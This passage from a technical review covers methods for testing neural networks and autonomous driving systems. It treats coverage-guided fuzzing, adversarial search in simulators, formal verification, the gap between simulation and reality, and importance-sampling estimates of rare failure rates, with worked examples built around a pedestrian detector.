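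A second experiment compared DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer that several later tools build on, with PGD, a standard attack that searches using only gradients. Each generated 1,000 images per network. Between 89% and 100% of PGD's images caused failures, compared with 62% to 94% of DeepHunter's, and PGD did better on seven of the eight networks. PGD's largest change to any pixel was also 3 to 100 times smaller. The pixel-change comparison is not entirely fair to DeepHunter, which rotates and shifts images. As Yan and colleagues acknowledge, this changes many pixels a great deal without changing what the picture shows.

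In a variation on this experiment, Yan and colleagues made the gradient search keep coverage almost constant, and it still found failures for nearly every image. The networks had many failures in states that earlier tests had already covered, so a tester who stopped because coverage had levelled off would have missed them.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggested that when tools with high coverage found many failures, this was probably due to their search for adversarial inputs rather than their coverage. Adversarial examples were found throughout the finely divided space that structural coverage criteria define, whereas natural images were very sparse in it.

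### Replies and newer criteria

Pei and colleagues tested the effect of DeepXplore's third term by running the tool on 2,000 digits with and without it, three times each. With the term, neuron coverage rose by little more than one percentage point and the number of disagreements fell by about 12%, but the images' diversity rose by between 7% and 30%. Defenders of coverage can cite this result, and Pei and colleagues argue that fewer, more varied failures are more valuable. However, they measure diversity as the average distance between a generated image and its seed, so an increase shows that the program altered the images more, not necessarily that it found more kinds of fault.

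Both 2020 studies evaluate tests largely by adversarial examples, which are failures but seldom corner cases. A criterion that is useless for predicting resistance to an attacker could still help a fuzzer find failures caused by fog. Yan and colleagues' paper leaves room for this objection, but neither study tested it directly.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) accepted the criticism and tried to build a better measure. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, they argued that a network works with distributions of activity across whole layers, so a criterion should describe those distributions instead of tracking neurons individually. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) critically reviewed this criterion in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*. According to Vekariya and colleagues, recent reviews show that it may lack two properties that testers take for granted, namely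 that adding a test never lowers coverage and that the order of the tests does not matter. In practice, the value can change considerably when the same images arrive in a different order, so a tester cannot sensibly stop just because coverage has reached a figure such as 90%.

### Seven criteria compared

Vekariya and colleagues asked in October 2026 which of the many available criteria a tester should choose for fuzzing. They combined seven criteria with three ways of selecting the next image from the queue and ran each combination on four datasets: MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, GTSRB German traffic signs, and CIFAR-100, which has small pictures of 100 kinds of object. Each of the 84 configurations ran for 15,000 rounds of fuzzing, by which point coverage had stopped rising.

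They used two more criteria that also work on a layer's outputs. MDSC measures how far an image lies from the training images of its predicted class, allowing for how widely that class scatters in each direction. LSCD uses only the distance from the centre of the class.

The table gives the average time per run for the five criteria with a published average, and the coverage that the failures from each run achieved on CIFAR-100:

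| Criterion that steered the search | Average time | Neuron coverage reached | k-multisection coverage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSCD | 2 h 8 min | 66.2% | 79.8% |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 2 h 28 min | 65.6% | 78.9% |
| MDSC | 2 h 32 min | 62.4% | 75.4% |
| Neuron coverage | 18 h 35 min | 63.1% | 74.9% |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | 52 h 29 min | 63.7% | 75.8% |

The ordinary test set reached 44.9% and 61.9%. All five searches went well beyond that and ended within about five points of each other, but the slowest took almost 25 times as long as the fastest. The k-multisection criterion is slow because the program tracks 1,500 sections for every neuron. On CIFAR-100 alone it ran for six and a half days, compared with about two hours for LSCD. Retraining on the failures gave similar gains whichever criterion had found them.

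A search guided by neuron coverage was not even especially good at raising it. On all four collections, its failures had the lowest or second-lowest neuron coverage of the seven. (These values describe only the failing images, so a search that found more of them may have had an advantage.) On house numbers, the ordinary test set, which the network classified with 93% accuracy, filled 86% of the distance-based buckets for surprise coverage, while the failures from the various searches filled only 48% to 61%. By that measure, a set made up entirely of failures was a worse test set than the ordinary one.

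Vekariya and colleagues recommend the three fast criteria, which is reasonable if a tester has already decided to use coverage. The study cannot show whether coverage helps at all, because it includes no run without coverage, such as one that returned altered images to the queue at random. If seven quite different signals lead to much the same result, each may be a good guide, or the fog and blur may cause most of the failures whichever signal is used.

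The choice of seeds made a clearer difference. TensorFuzz, an early fuzzer, picks its next image from the five most recent additions to the queue and one random image. The recent additions often descend from the same few seeds, and on average only 7% of the available seeds led to a failure. DeepHunter lowers an image's chance of selection each time it uses that image, which raised the figure to 65%. But it counts every altered image separately, so a seed with many descendants can still take up much of the budget. Vekariya and colleagues' own method, Equalized Sampling, counts selections per original seed and skips a seed after about 100 selections. With this method, 78% of the seeds led to a failure.

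Equalized Sampling's advantage over DeepHunter varied by dataset. It used 83% of the traffic-sign seeds, compared with DeepHunter's 65%, but on house numbers the two were nearly equal, at 49% and 48%. For the pedestrian detector, the difference could determine whether the search finds the fault. If only one seed shows a person with a small board, and that seed has only an average chance of contributing, TensorFuzz will probably never produce a failure from it.

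### An empty result and a long list

If a fuzzer runs for 15,000 rounds on the pedestrian detector and finds nothing, the developers learn that the changes it tried, on the seeds it selected, did not produce an error that the oracle recognised. As with any failure search, they can't calculate a failure rate from this without knowing the detection rates. For example, Pei and colleagues found nothing when they searched two nearly identical digit classifiers for failures. The networks were so alike that the search would have found nothing however many mistakes they shared.

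A formal verifier offers a stronger guarantee, a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit alters the classifier's answer for a given image. Yan and colleagues note that Reluplex, an early verifier, had been practical only for small networks, with 8 layers and 300 nodes, while DeepPoly could handle larger ones. The proof covers only the images and changes that someone specified, and in this field those are usually tiny changes to pixels.

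Developers can also test the search by planting faults. In mutation testing, they damage copies of the network on purpose and measure the share that the tests expose. If a search exposes 90 of 100 planted faults, its failure to find anything in the original network is some evidence that the network has few faults, provided that real faults are about as easy to find as planted ones. Vekariya and colleagues regard this as a more direct measure of a test set than coverage, though it takes a lot of computation to create and run many damaged networks.

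A high failure count is just as hard to interpret. DeepXplore moves on to another seed after its first disagreement, so 2,000 seeds give at most 2,000 failures in one pass. FuzzInsight can find many failures from a single seed, and its searches produced 923,289 on CIFAR-100 from 7,400 seeds. Pei and colleagues, who developed DeepXplore, warned that the number of failures is a poor measure for image tasks, because tiny changes to one failing image can produce arbitrarily many others with the same cause.

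Using one tool throughout does not solve the problem. These are FuzzInsight's totals for its four networks, next to their error rates on the ordinary test sets:

| Collection | Test error | Failures found | Failures per seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.02% | 163,327 | 16.6 |
| SVHN | 7.17% | 261,509 | 10.8 |
| GTSRB | 0.31% | 190,984 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.00% | 923,289 | 124.8 |

The traffic-sign network has the lowest test error, the digit network has the fewest failures, and the house-number network has the fewest failures per seed. These networks do different tasks, so no one has to choose between them, but the same disagreement between measures would matter when choosing between two versions of the pedestrian detector. The more accurate version supplies more seeds, which gives the fuzzer more chances to find failures in it. Testing both versions on one shared list of failures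 does not solve the problem if the list came from a search of the first version, because that search selected images the first version got wrong.

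## Searching driving and control systems in simulation

An image classifier produces one label per picture, and a search for its failures ends with a single wrong label. A network that drives a car produces many outputs a second, each of which affects what the camera records next. A failure of the whole car, such as a collision or a lane departure, usually results from a sequence of outputs.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

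Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, calculate how large a steering error a car can absorb. Their simulated Tesla Model 3 drives at 20 mph (8.94 metres per second) in a lane that leaves 0.67 metres free on either side, and a network sets the steering angle five times a second from a camera image. If the steering is off by a constant angle Δδ, in radians, for T seconds, the car moves sideways by about

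$$y=\frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

where v is the speed and L is the distance between the axles, 3.0 metres. The time is squared because the error keeps turning the car, and the further the car has turned, the faster it drifts.

Suppose one network steers 8.4 degrees too far left in one frame, 8.4 degrees too far right in the next, and perfectly after that. The car ends up pointing straight ahead, 16 centimetres off its line. A second network steers 0.84 degrees too far left for 1.85 seconds, or about nine frames, which moves the car the full 67 centimetres to the edge of its lane. A benchmark that counts a frame as wrong when the steering is off by more than one degree would give the first network two errors and the second none.

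Ghalan and colleagues made a similar mistake at first. They judged each network by its worst single frame, and therefore rejected networks that drove cleanly and ranked two test cases in the wrong order. No choice of threshold fixed this, so they switched to the average deviation along the route.

Timing matters in the same way for the pedestrian detector. Suppose a person is in view for 90 frames and two versions of the detector each miss 30 of them, so both have the same accuracy on these frames. One version misses every third frame, and the car's tracking software can easily bridge gaps that short. The other misses 30 frames in a row, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres without reacting.

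A driving network's errors also change its later inputs. A car that drifts towards the edge of its lane receives camera images from an unusual angle, and if the network was trained only on well-centred driving, it may steer even worse. Recorded frames cannot reproduce this effect, because they stay the same whatever the network outputs. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, cites evidence that tests on recorded inputs and tests in which the system drives can differ in which inputs they show to cause failures.

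### The search loop

To search for failures in a simulator, a tester first describes a scenario by a few numbers, such as the distance at which a pedestrian steps out, the pedestrian's walking speed and the density of the fog. A program then repeats four steps:

1. Choose values for these numbers.
2. Run the simulation.
3. Calculate how close the run came to a failure.
4. Use the results so far to choose the next values.

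The score in step 3 is often what engineers call the run's robustness, the margin by which it met a requirement. One standard benchmark requires a car with an automatic transmission to stay below 120 mph for the first 20 seconds. The robustness of a run is 120 minus the highest speed in those 20 seconds, so a run that peaks at 112 mph scores 8, and one that reaches 121 mph scores −1 and counts as a failure. In the pedestrian example, the score could be the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian.

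Optimisation uses these scores to move towards a failure. The program might run ten random scenarios, keep the three with the smallest gaps, vary them slightly and repeat until the smallest gap shrinks from six metres to zero. Bayesian optimisation is more useful here than with image classifiers because a simulated drive can take minutes.

A tester can also let the program choose disturbances during the drive, such as deleting the pedestrian from the detector's output in certain frames. The search might show that losing the pedestrian for a full second causes a collision, while scattered misses do not. The developers would then know which perception errors to look for, but not whether their detector makes them.

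The number of possible disturbances grows very quickly. In a 2023 experiment, a program controlled the eight cars nearest to the car under test and chose one of 33 moves for each every tenth of a second. That gives about 1.4 trillion combinations at each step, so the program has to learn a strategy rather than try them all.

### Predicting failures from weaker agents

Step 4 works badly if the only result is whether the run failed. In Uesato and colleagues' 2018 humanoid experiment, the median trained agent fell only about once in 110,000 episodes. Almost every test therefore had the same result, so an optimiser could not tell which tests came closer to failure. A program also could not learn to recognise dangerous starting postures from this agent, because it would have needed many examples of falls.

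But the agent had fallen often while it was still learning. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network, the failure predictor, on the starting posture, outcome and stage of training of these earlier episodes. The predictor estimated the probability of a fall for a given starting posture. To test the finished agent, the program drew a batch of random postures, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new batches until the agent fell. The researchers tested the simulated driving agents in the same way, using the shape of the track instead of the posture.

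| Task | Episodes to find a failure at random | Episodes with the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |

All the figures are medians over five agents, so the reductions do not exactly match the ratios of the other two columns. The reduction in time was smaller than the reduction in episodes. The expected time to find a fall was 77 hours with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the whole process was 61 times faster. With a physical robot and a person supervising it, each episode would cost much more, and the reduction in episodes would matter more than the training time.

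The method assumes that earlier agents fail in ways related to the failures of the final one. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified case in which the probability of failure is a product:

$$f(x,\theta)=g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

Here g(x) depends only on the starting condition x, and h(θ) only on the agent θ. If an early agent falls 1,000 times as often as the final one, but in the same postures, it provides examples of dangerous postures 1,000 times as fast. The predictor's estimate of how often the final agent falls may be wrong, but that does not affect the search, which depends only on identifying the worst postures.

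The assumption fails if training replaces one weakness with another. Suppose the final agent adopts a wider stance that makes it fall from postures the earlier agents handled well. The predictor would rate those postures as safe, so the search would rarely try them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient when the new failures look nothing like the old ones. Waymo's school-bus fault arose from a software release in August 2025, so records from earlier versions might have been little help in predicting it.

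The results on the two tasks suggest that the predictor learned something general about difficult starting conditions. When Uesato and colleagues reran the postures that had caused falls in training, they needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, and for one of the five humanoid agents, none of the old postures caused a fall.

### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. A tester can use this to train an adversary that controls the surrounding traffic and is rewarded when the car under test fails. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains surrounding vehicles this way against cars that follow fixed rules, and reports that the rule-following cars' total reward falls. But a lower reward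 does not prove that the rules are faulty, since an adversary can also cause crashes that no driver could avoid.

Like the failure predictor, the adversary has difficulty learning when failures are rare. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues gave their adversary a reward of 20 for a crash and nothing otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because the few informative moments were lost among nearly all the data, in which no crash was close to happening. They therefore removed every moment when a crash was not realistically possible within a short time, and joined the rest. This discarded 80.5% of the episodes completely and 99.3% of all time steps, and the adversary then learned to raise the crash rate.

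One of the crashes it found began when a car cut in ahead of the automated car and forced it to brake. This let another car, behind and to the right, change lanes 2.8 seconds later, and the cars collided. In another crash, three cars worked together to box in the automated car. The first crash could plausibly happen in ordinary traffic, but the second may hardly count as a corner case, because human drivers seldom coordinate an attack.

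In their main experiment, Feng and colleagues limited the adversary to keep the traffic realistic. All the surrounding cars normally followed a model of recorded human driving. At selected moments, the program made the most critical car perform a dangerous manoeuvre with a learned probability. Each test was a 400-metre drive on a simulated two-lane highway.

In ordinary simulated traffic, the car crashed about 37 times in 234 million tests, or 1.58 times per 10 million. In the trained traffic, it crashed about 10,000 times in 3.15 million tests. Feng and colleagues weighted each of these crashes by how likely its manoeuvres were in ordinary traffic, and the resulting crash rate matched the ordinary one within the precision of the experiment. They calculated that estimating the rate with a 30% margin of error would take about 190 million tests in ordinary traffic but only 91,000 in the trained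 traffic.

They also used a real car, a Lincoln MKZ with the open-source driving software Autoware, on two closed test tracks. The other cars existed only in a simulator, which synchronised their movements with the Lincoln's. The estimated crash rate reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. They calculated that ordinary traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million tests.

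These reductions apply only to the kinds of danger included in the traffic model. Feng and colleagues, for example, varied the manoeuvres of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather. They suggest that testers could add such conditions by collecting more data. Even an ideal adversary cannot produce a situation that the model leaves out, such as a pedestrian carrying a large board across the road.

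### Guiding a generative model towards failure

Generative models can widen the range of scenes because a tester does not have to describe each one by hand. Lambertenghi and colleagues' review covers 179 studies that try to make simulation match reality more closely. Of these, 41 use generative models or related methods to produce images and scenes, and 14 of the 41 use diffusion models. Diffusion models can now produce camera images, video, traffic scenes and the paths of several road users at once.

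In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model to choose tests. They first train it on random inputs to a system, such as throttle and brake signals over time, and the behaviour that follows. A second network learns to score these pairs of inputs and behaviour higher the closer they come to a failure. At each step of removing noise, the program steers the diffusion model towards pairs with higher scores. It then picks one of the resulting candidates, runs its inputs in the simulator and uses the result to improve the scoring network. The program reports a failure only if the simulator confirms it, so an inaccurate diffusion model can waste tests but cannot cause false reports.

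The nudging is meant to change the probability p(z) of a candidate z to

$$p_\beta(z)=\frac{p(z)\,e^{\beta S(z)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

where S(z) is the candidate's score, β sets the strength of the effect, and Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 is a failure, all failures score 1 and all other candidates score 0. With β = 5, each failure becomes 148 times as likely relative to the others, and failures rise from 0.1% of candidates to about 13%. If the scoring network had it backwards and gave failures the 0, their share would fall to about 1 in 148,000.

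Khandait and colleagues compared DiffTilt with FReaK, an established search tool that fits an approximate model of the system and calculates inputs likely to break a requirement. The table shows results for four of the requirements, with ten runs for each. DiffTilt had 4,000 training examples and started each search with 16 random tests. The chasing cars are five simulated vehicles in a line, and their requirements concern the distances between them.

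| Requirement | FReaK: successful runs | FReaK: average simulations | DiffTilt: successful runs | DiffTilt: average simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: speed below 120 mph | 10 | 4.8 | 0 | – |
| Chasing cars: CC4 | 10 | 176.7 | 3 | 25.3 |
| Chasing cars: CC5 | 10 | 48.2 | 9 | 19.7 |
| Chasing cars: CCx | 10 | 110.5 | 10 | 18.1 |

DiffTilt clearly lost on the transmission benchmark, where it found no failure for three of the ten requirements. Two of those three concern gears. Because a gear is either engaged or not, many different inputs get the same score, and the scores give the program no direction in which to search.

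DiffTilt's low averages on the chasing cars are partly due to its limit of 46 simulations per search. Searches that would have needed more could not enter its average, whereas FReaK's average of 176.7 shows that it was allowed to run longer. DiffTilt also used 4,000 training examples. If each took one simulation, DiffTilt would have to save 92 simulations per search, as it did on CCx, for about 43 searches to make up for them. Khandait and colleagues stress that one trained model can serve many requirements, which could make the training worthwhile.

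DiffTilt did best with a simulated tractor and trailer, succeeding in every run on all six layouts. FReaK succeeded in only some runs on four layouts and did about as well as DiffTilt on the other two, which were tight parking spaces. The requirement was that the vehicle never reach its goal, so the "failure" to be found was a successful manoeuvre. DiffTilt could also use a detailed score for progress towards the goal, which FReaK could not. The result is evidence that DiffTilt can find rare behaviour when it has such a score. None of the three test systems was a neural network.

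### Proofs between test cases

Any search leaves gaps between its tests. A car might keep its lane in clear weather and in thick fog but leave it in thin fog. Ghalan and colleagues tried to close such gaps with formal verification. They used two simulated roads, a highway and an arterial road. For each road, they trained one small steering network on clear images only and another on a mixture of clear weather, fog, night and low sun.

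They then rendered pairs of images from the same camera positions along each road, one clear and one with, say, fog, and defined a blend of the two:

$$x(s)=x_{\text{clear}}+s\,(x_{\text{fog}}-x_{\text{clear}}),\qquad 0\le s\le 1$$

A program called CROWN passes the whole range of s through the network at once and works out limits for every neuron's output. For example, if a neuron calculates 2s − 1 and replaces negative results with zero, its output must lie between 0 and 1. The steering angle must stay within the limits at the last layer. These limits may be wider than necessary but never too narrow, and dividing the range of s into 16 pieces keeps them fairly tight.

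A network passes if no choice of fog strengths can move its average steering along the road by more than 0.84 degrees from its steering in clear weather. The strength may differ at each camera position. The arterial road had 133 positions, so testing every combination of ten strengths would take 10¹³³ drives. Proving that a network passes takes a few minutes, about as long as one simulated drive.

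On the highway, the proofs and the drives agreed in all six cases with fog, night or low sun. On the arterial road, they agreed in four of six. The network with mixed training drove safely there in fog and at night but did not pass the proof, because fog or darkness that varied in certain patterns along the road could push its average too far. A single setting in the simulator cannot produce such a pattern, although patchy fog on a real road might.

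The network trained only on clear images performed worst at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun. In full fog on the arterial road, its average deviation was 0.69 of the allowed amount, but at 41% strength it was 1.01. In low sun, the figure was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at 60%. Ghalan and colleagues believe this explains why the car left its lane in both conditions. The explanation is incomplete, since those drives were at full strength, where the average was well within the limit. Large errors in opposite directions on different bends can cancel out in an average over a whole road. The researchers have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, and they call their evidence of failures between test cases preliminary.

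A blend of a clear image and a foggy one may also differ from real thin fog. Ghalan and colleagues had already discarded a formula that reproduced the simulator's fog quite well, because the network reacted to it much more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. The proof measures deviation from the network's steering in clear weather, so it does not establish that this steering was right. In low sun on the arterial road, the network with mixed training passed the proof, but at its worst point in the simulated drive it used up all 2.19 feet of free space.

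The method needs small networks because the computation it requires grows with network size. The largest of the four networks had about 102,000 neurons and controlled only the steering. A proof about fog also does not cover pedestrians with boards unless the tester supplies images of them.

### From the simulator to the road

A crash in a simulator depends on the simulated tyres, cameras and pedestrians as well as on the driving software. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways this can mislead testers. False alarms are failures that would not happen in reality, and engineers may waste time on them. False confidence arises when simulated conditions are easier than real ones, so failures that would occur on the road do not appear in the simulator. They cite studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, and others in which only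 some simulated failures recurred on a physical vehicle.

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared a small physical car with a faithful virtual copy and still found critical differences between them. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that tests on small vehicles alone do not establish that the results carry over to full-size cars.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared real-world driving with software-only simulation, a physical vehicle connected to a simulation, and mixed reality, which combines physical driving with virtual elements. Critical failures often took different forms across the set-ups. Differences in what the system perceived affected its behaviour more than differences in how the vehicle responded to commands. Only mixed reality reproduced the failures seen in the real world. This supports Feng and colleagues' decision to put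 a real car among virtual traffic, but it does not validate their particular set-up.

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, similarly found that engineers who test such systems judge whether a simulator is good enough by its purpose. A simulator that is adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, because light, shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are expensive or difficult to reproduce. A simulated crash caused by a badly timed lane change is therefore probably more credible than one caused by a missed pedestrian in artificial fog. If a simulated search suggested that the detector misses people with boards, the developers could easily check this by testing it on photographs of real people with boards.

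There seems to be no general figure for how often simulated failures recur on full-size cars, and one figure would be unlikely to suit every simulator. Some researchers have compared the two directly, including Fremont and colleagues, who, according to Lambertenghi and colleagues, specified scenarios in a simulator and then repeated matching ones with a real vehicle. But only 61 of the 235 studies report measurements of more than one of these: what the sensors detect, how the system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe. Many of the others may show that a simulated image looks more realistic without showing that the test result would be the same on the road.

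Developers can estimate the share of false alarms for their own simulator by repeating a random sample of its failures on a track. If 12 of 20 recur, the true share that would recur is probably between about 39% and 78%. False confidence is harder to measure because the simulator does not produce the failures they would need to repeat. They have to wait until their cars fail on real roads, then recreate the conditions in the simulator and count how many of the failures occur there too.

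## Estimating failure rates from tests chosen to fail

A company that has found 50 crashes in 1,000 simulator runs chosen by a search still has to decide whether its car is safe enough for public roads. The 5% share of failures does not help with that decision because it depends on how the search chose the runs. A search that devoted more of its runs to dangerous scenarios would have produced a higher share with the same car.

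The company can still calculate a failure rate if it knows how much more often each scenario came up in the search than it does in use. This is importance sampling, which Feng and colleagues used to estimate a crash rate from their trained traffic.

### Weighting the failures

In the integral for the failure rate λ, I(x) marks the failing inputs and Op(x) is the operational profile. A tester who draws inputs from a different distribution q(x) can multiply and divide by q(x) without changing the total:

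$$\lambda=\int I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx=\int I(x)\,\frac{Op(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx$$

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from q, so the tester can estimate it from n such inputs:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,I(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{Op(x)}{q(x)}$$

If the sampler draws an input 100 times as often as it occurs in use, a failure on that input counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as the sampling distribution q gives every failing input in the operational profile some chance of being selected.

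Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector have fixed its ordinary errors and know of one remaining fault. One in every 10,000 frames shows a pedestrian in front of a low sun, and the detector misses the pedestrian in one in ten of those frames. The true failure rate is therefore 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001. The developers sort their recordings into low-sun frames and all others, then write a sampler that picks a low-sun frame half the time and otherwise picks from the other frames in their usual proportions.

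In 1,000 tests, the sampler draws about 500 low-sun frames, and the detector fails on about 50. Each of these failures has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{50\times 0.0002}{1{,}000}=0.00001$$

which is the true rate. A sampler that picked low-sun frames 90% of the time would produce about 90 failures, but each would have a weight of only 0.00011, and the estimate would be the same.

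The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Operational testing would need about five million frames to reach the same precision. A sample of 1,000 random frames would have a 99% chance of containing no failures.

These savings depend on knowing the operational profile. If low-sun pedestrians really appear in 3 of every 10,000 frames, the estimate is a third of the true value, and further tests will not correct it.

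### A failure region nobody suspects

Now add the people carrying boards, who also appear in 1 of every 10,000 frames and whom the detector always misses. The true failure rate is then 0.00011. The developers do not know about this fault, so the board-carriers are somewhere among the "other" frames, which the sampler draws only half the time. Each test has a 1 in 20,000 chance of including one, half the chance that a random frame would have. The probability that 1,000 tests include none is

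$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000}\approx 0.95$$

The developers therefore have a 95% chance of getting the same 50 failures and the same estimate of 0.00001, which is now one-eleventh of the true rate. The confidence interval they calculate from their sample is about 0.000007 to 0.000013, which is also far too low.

In most of the remaining cases, the sampler draws exactly one board-carrier. That failure has a weight of almost 2, so the estimate is about 0.002, 18 times too high. The estimates average to the right value over many repetitions, but developers usually run such a test once.

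Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts, which shows where the problem lies:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\lambda)=\frac{\lambda^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here r is the share of the sampler's tests that fail, and χ² measures how much the mix of failures in the tests differs from the mix in use. If the two mixes are the same, χ² is zero. When low sun is the only fault, χ² is zero and r is 0.05, which gives the standard error of 14%. With the board-carriers, ten of every eleven failures in use involve a board, compared with about one in a thousand of the sampler's failures. This makes χ² about 826 and raises the standard error to about four times the failure rate. Operational testing on 1,000 random frames would have a standard error of about three times the failure rate, so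 importance sampling is worse here.

The developers cannot calculate χ² without knowing about the failures they missed. Testers often check the effective sample size instead, which is small if a few failures carry most of the weight. For m observed failures with weights w₁ to w_m, the ratio

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{m\sum_i w_i^2}$$

is 1 if all the weights are equal and close to 1/m if one failure dominates. The 50 low-sun failures all have the same weight, so this check gives a perfect result. Yang and colleagues warn that the ratio can stay high even if failures outside the sample make χ² arbitrarily large.

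The developers can still bound the failure rate for the rest of the profile. About 500 of their tests were random draws from everything except low-sun frames, and none failed. By the 3/n bound, the failure rate on those frames is below 0.006 with 95% confidence. The overall failure rate is therefore 0.00001 from low sun plus up to 0.006 from everything else. They would need 300,000 random frames without a failure to lower the second figure to 0.00001. Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed only for failures that the sampler draws more often, and the developers designed this sampler around the one fault they knew about.

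### Learning where to sample

A sampler can also learn from data which conditions are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor, which they trained on the falls of earlier versions of an agent, to estimate failure rates as well as to find failures. They first worked out which distribution q would give the most precise estimate. If f(x) is the probability that the agent fails from starting condition x, the best choice is

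$$q(x)\propto\sqrt{f(x)}\;Op(x)$$

The square root appears because the same starting posture can, by chance, lead to a fall in one run and not in another. If two postures are equally common, but one has a 4% chance of a fall and the other a 1% chance, the best sampler draws the first twice as often as the second. If it drew the first posture four times as often, falls from the second would be few and heavily weighted, and the tester would need about 11% more runs for the same precision. Drawing the two equally often would also require about 11% more runs.

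Nobody knows f(x) exactly, so the method uses the predictor's estimate of it:

1. Draw a starting condition x at random from the operational profile.
2. Keep it with probability √f(x). Otherwise discard it without running the agent, and return to step 1.
3. Run the agent. If it fails, count the failure as 1/√f(x).
4. After the planned number of runs, average these counts and multiply by the mean of √f(x) over a large number of random starting conditions.

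For example, a posture with a predicted risk of 1% has a one in ten chance of being kept, and a fall from it counts as ten falls. Only step 3 requires substantial resources. If the predictor overstates every risk by the same factor, the error cancels out in step 4.

The 2018 experiments measured how many runs each method needed to come within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. The true rates came from separate random tests, with 5 million runs for the simulated car and 20 million for the humanoid.

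| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 runs | 750 runs | 14 times |
| Humanoid | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs | 34 times |

These reductions are much smaller than the predictor's 198-fold and 3,100-fold reductions for finding a single failure. Finding one failure only requires testing the most dangerous known posture, but an estimate has to include every kind of failure that contributes much to the total. Uesato and colleagues take the results as evidence that their sampler covered all the important failures, since badly undersampling one kind would have made the estimates very unstable. That argument is sound here because they repeated the estimates many times and compared them with millions of random runs. A tester with only one set of 15,000 runs could not check the sampler's coverage this way.

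The estimates also helped in choosing between agents. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. Even after 500,000 runs, random testing had found no falls in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen with the predictor's help fell less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing. Taking the last version would have been a poor strategy because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

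If the predictor rates a dangerous posture as safe, the method will often underestimate the failure rate. In the low-sun example, a predictor based only on low sun would set f(x) to zero for all other frames, so the "best" sampler would draw only low-sun frames. This would reduce the standard error from 14% to about 9%, but it would also reduce the chance of testing a board-carrier from 5% to zero.

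Uesato and colleagues mention several things that reduce this danger. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risks, and the humanoid's predictor gave higher risks to postures unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running random tests alongside the chosen ones and using the random estimate if the random tests find at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing compared with random testing alone, but it helps only when failures are common enough for random testing to find several.

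### Choosing which images to label

Labelling is usually the most expensive step in testing an image classifier. A company may have a million recorded frames and can run its classifier on all of them overnight, but it can pay people to label only a few hundred. It can use the classifier's outputs to help choose which frames to label.

DeepEST, the method from *Operation is the hardest teacher*, selects its first image at random. After that, it makes about four in five of its choices in proportion to some warning sign, such as low confidence, and the rest at random. (The warning sign takes effect only after DeepEST has selected an image on which it was strong enough, such as one with a confidence below 0.7.) At each step k, it calculates an estimate of the network's failure rate on the whole collection:

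$$z_k=\frac{1}{N}\left(E_k+\frac{y_k}{q_k}\right)$$

where N is the number of images in the collection, E_k is the number of errors found so far, and q_k is the probability with which the method chose the new image. The value of y_k is 1 if the network was wrong on that image and 0 if it was right. An error on an image that had a 1 in 500 chance of selection therefore counts as 500 errors. The final estimate is the average over all steps.

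The 2021 evaluation used five networks, with 10,000 test images for each serving as operational data. Each method selected 200 images for labelling in each of 30 runs. The table compares random sampling with two versions of DeepEST, one that uses confidence as its warning sign and one that combines confidence with an image's distance from the training data. Precision is random sampling's mean squared error divided by the method's, so a value above 1 means a better estimate than random sampling gives.

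| Images and network accuracy | Errors found: random | Errors found: confidence | Errors found: combined | Precision: confidence | Precision: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 99.1% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| MNIST, 98.7% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 93.6% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
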